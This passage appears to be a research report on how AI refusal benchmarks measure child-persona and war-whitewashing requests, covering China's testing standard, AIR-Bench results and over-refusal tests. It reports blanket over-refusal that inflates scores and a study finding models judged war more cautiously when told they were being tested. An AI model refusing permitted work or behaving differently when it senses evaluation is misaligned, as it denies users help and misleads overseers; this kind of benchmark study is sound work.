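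The method works better for prompts about weapons than for prompts about history. ADL's software searched for words such as "kill", "murder" and "weapon" and treated them as signs of harm. A model that answered the denial prompt by explaining that the Nazis murdered six million Jews would use such words, while a smooth denial might use none of them. People reviewed some of the results and the researchers tried to allow for context, but ADL accepts that some responses may still be misclassified, so the 14 percent could be too high or too low.

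A model can also score well by refusing everything. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reached 0.99 (99 on the same scale) because it declined nearly every prompt, so ADL left it out of most of its results. GPT-5 scored 0.75, lower than the older GPT-4o's 0.94. ADL thinks this is probably because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which means answering the harmless part of a request instead of declining all of it. Asked about an antisemitic stereotype, a model that answers this way can explain what is wrong with the stereotype, but it would score lower than a model that refuses, because the test counts refusals.

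### China's limits in both directions

China's testing standard penalises chatbots for refusing too much as well as too little. The country's cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has included it since November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when they decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

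Under the 2024 text, a company builds several sets of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each.

| Question set | Minimum size | Sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |

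The set of questions that a model should refuse has to include at least 20 on each of 17 risks, among them subversion, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and several kinds of discrimination. The list has no separate entry for child personas or for content that beautifies war, although a general entry for content that other laws forbid would cover the latter. The set of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, culture, history, and heroes and martyrs, among other subjects. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator with a chatbot that refuses all questions about politics or war.

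The second limit is a good idea that other countries could adopt. Without it, a nervous company is safest refusing any doubtful request, including one from a history teacher who wants a wartime poster translated. A written limit also makes a company measure its needless refusals, which Anthropic does voluntarily.

However, both limits apply to the sample as a whole, not to each subject. A subject with the minimum of 20 questions makes up 4 percent of a set of 500, or about 12 questions in a sample of 300, and the pass mark allows 15 mistakes. A model could therefore answer every question on one forbidden subject and still pass if it refused all the other forbidden questions. It could also refuse every question about history and still pass.

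The standard also doesn't define a good answer. Its limit on refusals makes a chatbot discuss the 1979 war with Vietnam, but the people who grade the answers decide whether it may call the war an invasion. This puts strong pressure on the chatbot to give Beijing's account.

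## What refusal tests show about the two categories

AIR-Bench 2024 grades each subject separately, unlike China's standard, so Zeng and colleagues could see that models rarely refused to build a child persona or whitewash a war. How alarming this is depends on what the requests asked for and what the researchers counted as a refusal.

### How AIR-Bench 2024 works

A language model drafted requests for each of the 314 risk categories in AIR 2024, and people edited the drafts. The researchers wanted every request to make its risky purpose clear. Some versions reworded a request in an uncommon dialect. Others claimed the backing of an authority, because a model might do for a supposed professor what it would refuse to do for an anonymous user. The 5,694 requests average about 18 per category, which would fit six different requests in three versions each.

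The researchers sent the requests to 22 models from ten companies. They set the temperature to zero to limit randomness and cut each reply off at 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. A judge model graded the replies, using separate instructions for each category because bad replies about malware and war look very different. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full help 0. The researchers also counted it as a refusal when Google's filter blocked a request to one of its Gemini models.

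To check the judge, five members of the team graded 1,716 replies by the same rules. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of replies that got the same grade from both and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The judge reached 0.86, while an earlier method that used one set of instructions for every category had reached 0.69.

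This is a good result for the benchmark overall, but it is weak evidence about these two categories. The 1,716 replies were to only 78 requests, about five from each of the 16 level-2 groups. Violence & Extremism contains 24 categories, so there was about a one in five chance that any of its five requests concerned whitewashing. Child personas share a group with six other categories, so the chance for them was about even. The graders also followed the same rules as the judge. Their agreement shows that the judge applied those rules properly, but the rules could still be too strict or too lax.

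The researchers mainly report the refusal rate, which is the share of replies that scored 1. Suppose an invented model answers 18 requests to whitewash wars. It helps fully with 15, helps partly with two and refuses one. Then

refusal rate = 1/18 ≈ 5.6%,

mean score = (15 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/18 = 2/18 ≈ 11.1%.

Both figures describe the same replies, but one is twice the other. Later results are usually mean scores, so comparing them directly with a refusal rate from 2024 could falsely suggest progress.

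A sample of 18 requests is also small. One more refusal would double the invented model's refusal rate. A model that refused none of the 18 could still refuse up to about 15 percent of similar requests, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the 18 are really six requests in three versions each, that limit rises to about 39 percent. Testing 22 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all answered the same 18 requests.

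### The result in 2024

The best models refused 89 percent of all requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused most often, and Databricks' DBRX Instruct refused least. Advice in heavily regulated industries, such as law and medicine, was the only level-3 group with low refusal rates for every model.

Five single categories from other groups had similarly low refusal rates: whitewashing acts of war, presenting a child persona, describing people's identity by their occupation, classifying people by region, and classifying people by age. Zeng and colleagues write that some of these categories had refusal rates at or close to zero for nearly all models, but they don't specify which categories. The Stanford NLP Group (2024) hosts a file of scores for every level-4 category, including the two this report covers.

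Models often refused closely related categories of request at very different rates. Claude 3 Sonnet refused about 70 percent of requests to make automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90 percent of those about social scoring, profiling or insurance, but fewer than 20 percent of those about jobs or housing. Turning someone down for a flat can hurt them as much as giving them a bad social score, but it sounds like ordinary office work, as do designing a chatbot and writing about a war.

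These models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the result is now history.

### Whether newer models refuse more

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, lists eight newer models' scores from Stanford's October 2025 leaderboard. Both categories belong to the level-1 group Content Safety Risks.

| Model | Average score | Content Safety Risks |
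|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The top scores have barely changed since 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 scored lower than many older models. GPT-5 had the highest average, but content safety was its weakest area.

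These figures don't show whether models improved in the two categories. Content Safety Risks has 79 categories in AIR 2024, so the two make up about 2.5 percent of it. If GPT-5 had failed every request in both, it could still have scored 0.83 for the group. Stanford's database now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The database also holds the individual grades of 66 models, which would show how each handled the two categories, but nobody seems to have published that analysis.

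*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), which appeared in July, is the closest thing to an update. It has new requests for every category and adds 21 risks from recent laws and guidelines. A language model wrote the requests in the personas of various people to make them sound more natural, and a second model criticised the drafts. Each of 14 models received two requests per category, each in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.4-mini graded the 2,680 replies from each model on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

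The published scores are for level-3 groups, so whitewashing counts towards Celebrating Suffering and child personas count towards Endangerment, Harm, or Abuse of Children.

| Model | All categories | Celebrating Suffering | Endangerment, Harm, or Abuse of Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
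| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Twelve of the 14 models answered the requests themselves. Eleven of those twelve scored lower on Celebrating Suffering than overall, with an average of 0.36 against 0.57. Nine scored higher on the child group than overall, with an average of 0.63.

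Two models' overall scores in Celebrating Suffering are extreme enough to put limits on their whitewashing scores, which cover only eight replies per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about one point across the group, so it must have scored at least seven out of eight on whitewashing. Mistral Large gained only about one point across the group, so it can't have scored more than one out of eight. At least one newer model therefore does far better on whitewashing than nearly all the 2024 models did, and at least one still helps almost every time. Both conclusions rest on two requests in four languages.

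The same reasoning doesn't work for child personas, because Claude Haiku 4.5 could have failed most of the persona requests, passed everything else in the group and still scored 0.86. No published score shows whether refusals of child personas have risen along with the average scores.

### High scores that come from filters

The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 overall. *AIR-BENCH Live* attributes this entirely to moderation on the companies' servers, which blocked every request before it reached the model. The blocked requests therefore included those about child personas and whitewashing.

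They also include the requests for legal, medical and financial advice. People often ask chatbots for such advice, and a company that blocked all of it would lose customers. The filters may instead have reacted to the suspicious wording of the benchmark's requests, or even to an account sending thousands of them. The study included no harmless requests for comparison, so its results don't distinguish between these possibilities, and the two scores are no evidence that either model has learned anything about child personas or war.

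*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that benchmarks often report a single refusal rate that combines blocks by an input classifier, refusals by the model and removals by an output filter. The study tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. A classifier blocked 17.4 percent of them and the model refused another 6.2 percent, so almost three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier.

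Whether the model or a filter refused makes no difference to a user of the finished product, but it matters a great deal to a character platform that rents the model, since the platform may get a different filter or none at all. AIR-Bench 2024 also mixed the two kinds of refusal by counting blocked Gemini requests as refusals.

### Why one average is a poor guide

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have one general tendency to refuse, strong in some and weak in others. If they did, a model's overall average would still be informative, because a cautious model would be cautious about everything, including war propaganda. The paper used the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, one of the refusal tests in HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks run by Stanford.

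The simplest version of the idea predicts whether a model will pass a request from three numbers:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the request, a is how sharply the request separates cautious models from careless ones, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Stewart and colleagues fitted this equation to 80 percent of the results and used it to predict the rest. They measured the error as log-loss, on which lower is better.

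With one tendency per model, the error was 0.470, or 0.322 in the best version. It fell to 0.258 when each model had separate tendencies for direct requests, requests buried in a longer text and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. So a model's overall refusal rate leaves out a good deal about how it will respond to a particular kind of request. The study used HarmBench rather than AIR-Bench, and it did not examine child personas or whitewashing. But AIR-Bench covers a much wider range of subjects, from payday lending to nuclear weapons, so there is even less reason to expect a single tendency behind its average.

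### Three explanations for the low rates

Zeng and colleagues treat refusal as the correct response to a risky request. If they are right, the low refusal rates in 2024 mean that models lacked protection against these uses. But the rates could also be low because many of the requests were harmless, or because the grading counted any help as a failure. All three explanations could be true at once, so it matters how much each contributes.

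Hardly any developer wanted its models to refuse these requests, so hardly any would have trained them to do so. Only Baidu and DeepSeek had banned whitewashing war. Baidu had no model among the 22 tested. DeepSeek, which was also the probable source of the persona ban, had only a downloadable model in the test, and its war rule did not cover that model. The benchmark therefore graded almost every model by rules that its developer had not adopted.

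This makes it likely that protection really was missing, since a company has little reason to train a model to follow a competitor's rule. It also makes "failure" a misleading word for some of the results. When a Claude model helped someone design a nonsexual child character, Anthropic's policy allowed it. Helping someone deny a massacre would be a failure even if the developer's policy allowed it.

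Some of the requests may have been harmless, even though the researchers designed them to convey a clear risky intention. Someone can clearly intend to do what an entry forbids without intending any harm, as the makers of simulated pupils and child witnesses do. Refusing to help them would not make a model safer.

Requests about war vary in the same way, from a pupil's debate speech to ten fake news reports saying that no civilians died in Bucha. A benchmark could put either one under the same entry.

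The three other categories with very low rates support this explanation. Hospitals classify patients by age, shops classify customers by region, and almost everyone describes people by occupation. Such classifications can also be used to discriminate, but a model can't tell from the task alone whether they will be. Unlike torture or nerve gas, all five categories have a harmless everyday form, which is probably part of why models refused them so rarely.

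The newer benchmark partly tests whether harmless wording is the main cause of low scores. The model writing its requests was instructed to make the risky intention as clear as possible, and a filter removed words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical". If harmless wording were the main cause, these steps should have raised scores. Yet most models still scored poorly on Celebrating Suffering, even compared with their own averages. This suggests missing protection matters more there, although the group covers three categories besides whitewashing. For child personas, the better guess is still that the requests were harmless, because the persona entry is so broad and models did reasonably well on its group as a whole.

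The grading is strict, because only a reply that scores 1 counts towards the refusal rate. Suppose a pupil asks for a speech defending the 1939 invasion of Poland. One model writes it without inventing any facts and adds a note on the Nuremberg verdict. Another writes a leaflet claiming that Poland attacked first. Both replies would count as failures, even if the judge gave the first one 0.5.

The 512-token limit could make this worse, because many essays put the case for a war before the objections. If the reply was cut off at that point, the judge may have read only the favourable half.

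*AIR-BENCH Live* also reran the 2024 requests with its own judge, which gives a rough idea of how much grading affects the scores. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.59, compared with 0.48 on Stanford's leaderboard, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.68 instead of 0.74. Changing the judge probably explains some of these differences, though the model versions may have differed too. In Inspect Evals' *AIR Bench*, a rerun published by the British government, refusal rates for GPT-4o differed from the original ones by about 10 percent, but it tested a newer version of the model. Shifts of this size matter when models have similar scores, but they are too small to turn a rate near zero into a high one, so an unreliable judge is not the main explanation.

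A judge that rewarded good answers as well as refusals could change the results much more. Zeng and colleagues caution that refusing everything may not be ideal, but their scale gives a perfect score to a model that does so.

### Tests of the opposite mistake

XSTest is the best-known test of over-refusal. It contains 450 prompts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*. Some are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and others are similar but unsafe. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every prompt that contains the word "kill" or by answering everything.

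Most models no longer make these mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives XSTest scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for six models from six companies, and Stanford marks the test as saturated. Grok 4 scored 0.97 on XSTest but only 0.40 on HarmBench. It usually distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones when the difference was simple, but it still helped with many of HarmBench's more difficult requests.

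A high XSTest score therefore does not guarantee good judgement about a simulated child witness or a debate speech. In those cases the user really does want the model to speak as a child or defend an invasion, so the model has to work out why, not just recognise that a dangerous-sounding word is harmless. Models also do much worse on harder requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, six models refused between 6.2 and 32.8 percent of requests, not counting those that a classifier blocked.

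Some developers treat refusal as a failure. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), from the American company Nous Research, describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 requests in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals. The company's own Hermes 4 came first with 57.1, while Grok 4 scored 51.3 and GPT-5 scored 11.3. AIR-Bench ranks GPT-5 above Grok 4.

Even RefusalBench awards points for refusal in three categories, which include harm to minors but not propaganda. People who disagree about almost everything a chatbot should refuse evidently agree that it should refuse to harm children, but not that it should refuse to play every character under 18.

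### What a better test would score

A better test would compare each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, already does this for other risks. Experts wrote its harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart. It also has a separate grading guide for each request, and a panel of judge models instead of one. The same design could work for child personas and war, with requests such as these:

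| Request | Good reply |
|---|---|
| A trainee social worker wants to practise questioning a six-year-old | Plays the child |
| Someone wants a "twelve-year-old" who will befriend children in an online game and deny being a machine | Refuses |
| A pupil has to defend the invasion of Poland in a debate | Writes a one-sided speech without false claims |
| Someone wants news reports saying that nobody died at Srebrenica | Refuses and says what the courts found |

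The test could combine the two kinds of request in one score, known in medicine as Youden's J:

J = H + B − 1,

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely and B is the share of harmless requests that it answers well. A model that refuses everything has H = 1 and B = 0, so it scores 0. So does a model that helps with everything. One that handles 90 percent of the harmful requests safely and answers 80 percent of the harmless ones well scores 0.7. The test should still report H and B separately, because some buyers will care more about one than the other.

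In a test for whitewashing, the judge should read the whole reply and compare it with a list of established facts, because a refusal is often the wrong thing to look for. This would also catch a model that never refuses and says nothing false but always leaves out the deaths. The comparison takes a lot of work as a safeguard, because it has to cover every reply a chatbot writes, but a test has only a fixed set of replies, and historians could write the lists in advance.

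The test also needs many more requests. If a model refuses half of 18 unrelated requests, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. With 200 requests, it is about 7. A reworded request doesn't count as a new one in this calculation.

Researchers should test models under the system prompts that real products use. *MinorBench* (2025), a test in which the user is a child, put the same 299 questions to six models under four different system prompts. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3 percent of them under one system prompt and 97 percent under another. The refusal rate of a model based on DeepSeek's R1 rose only from 6.4 to 22.4 percent. Some models therefore respond to system prompts much less than others, and a single refusal rate can't describe a model that will run on a homework site, a character platform and a museum's website.

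The requests should also look like ordinary use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in 32 invented situations. It repeated each question ten times with and without a sentence indicating that the model was taking an alignment test. The sentence lowered the models' average willingness by 13.43 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and willingness fell in all 20 models.

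The effect may differ in size when models describe a war rather than decide whether to start one. But a benchmark is fairly easy to recognise as a test when its requests are openly malicious. If models describe wars more carefully when they recognise a test, their scores will be better than their everyday behaviour. Researchers could check this by mixing the test requests with ordinary ones, or by comparing scores with samples of real conversations that a company agrees to share.

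Sexualised child personas need a separate test because requests for them have no harmless version to use as a comparison. A model should therefore refuse every such request, including one made an hour into a conversation. Companies and legally authorised bodies would have to run this test, and they could publish the failure rate without publishing the conversations.
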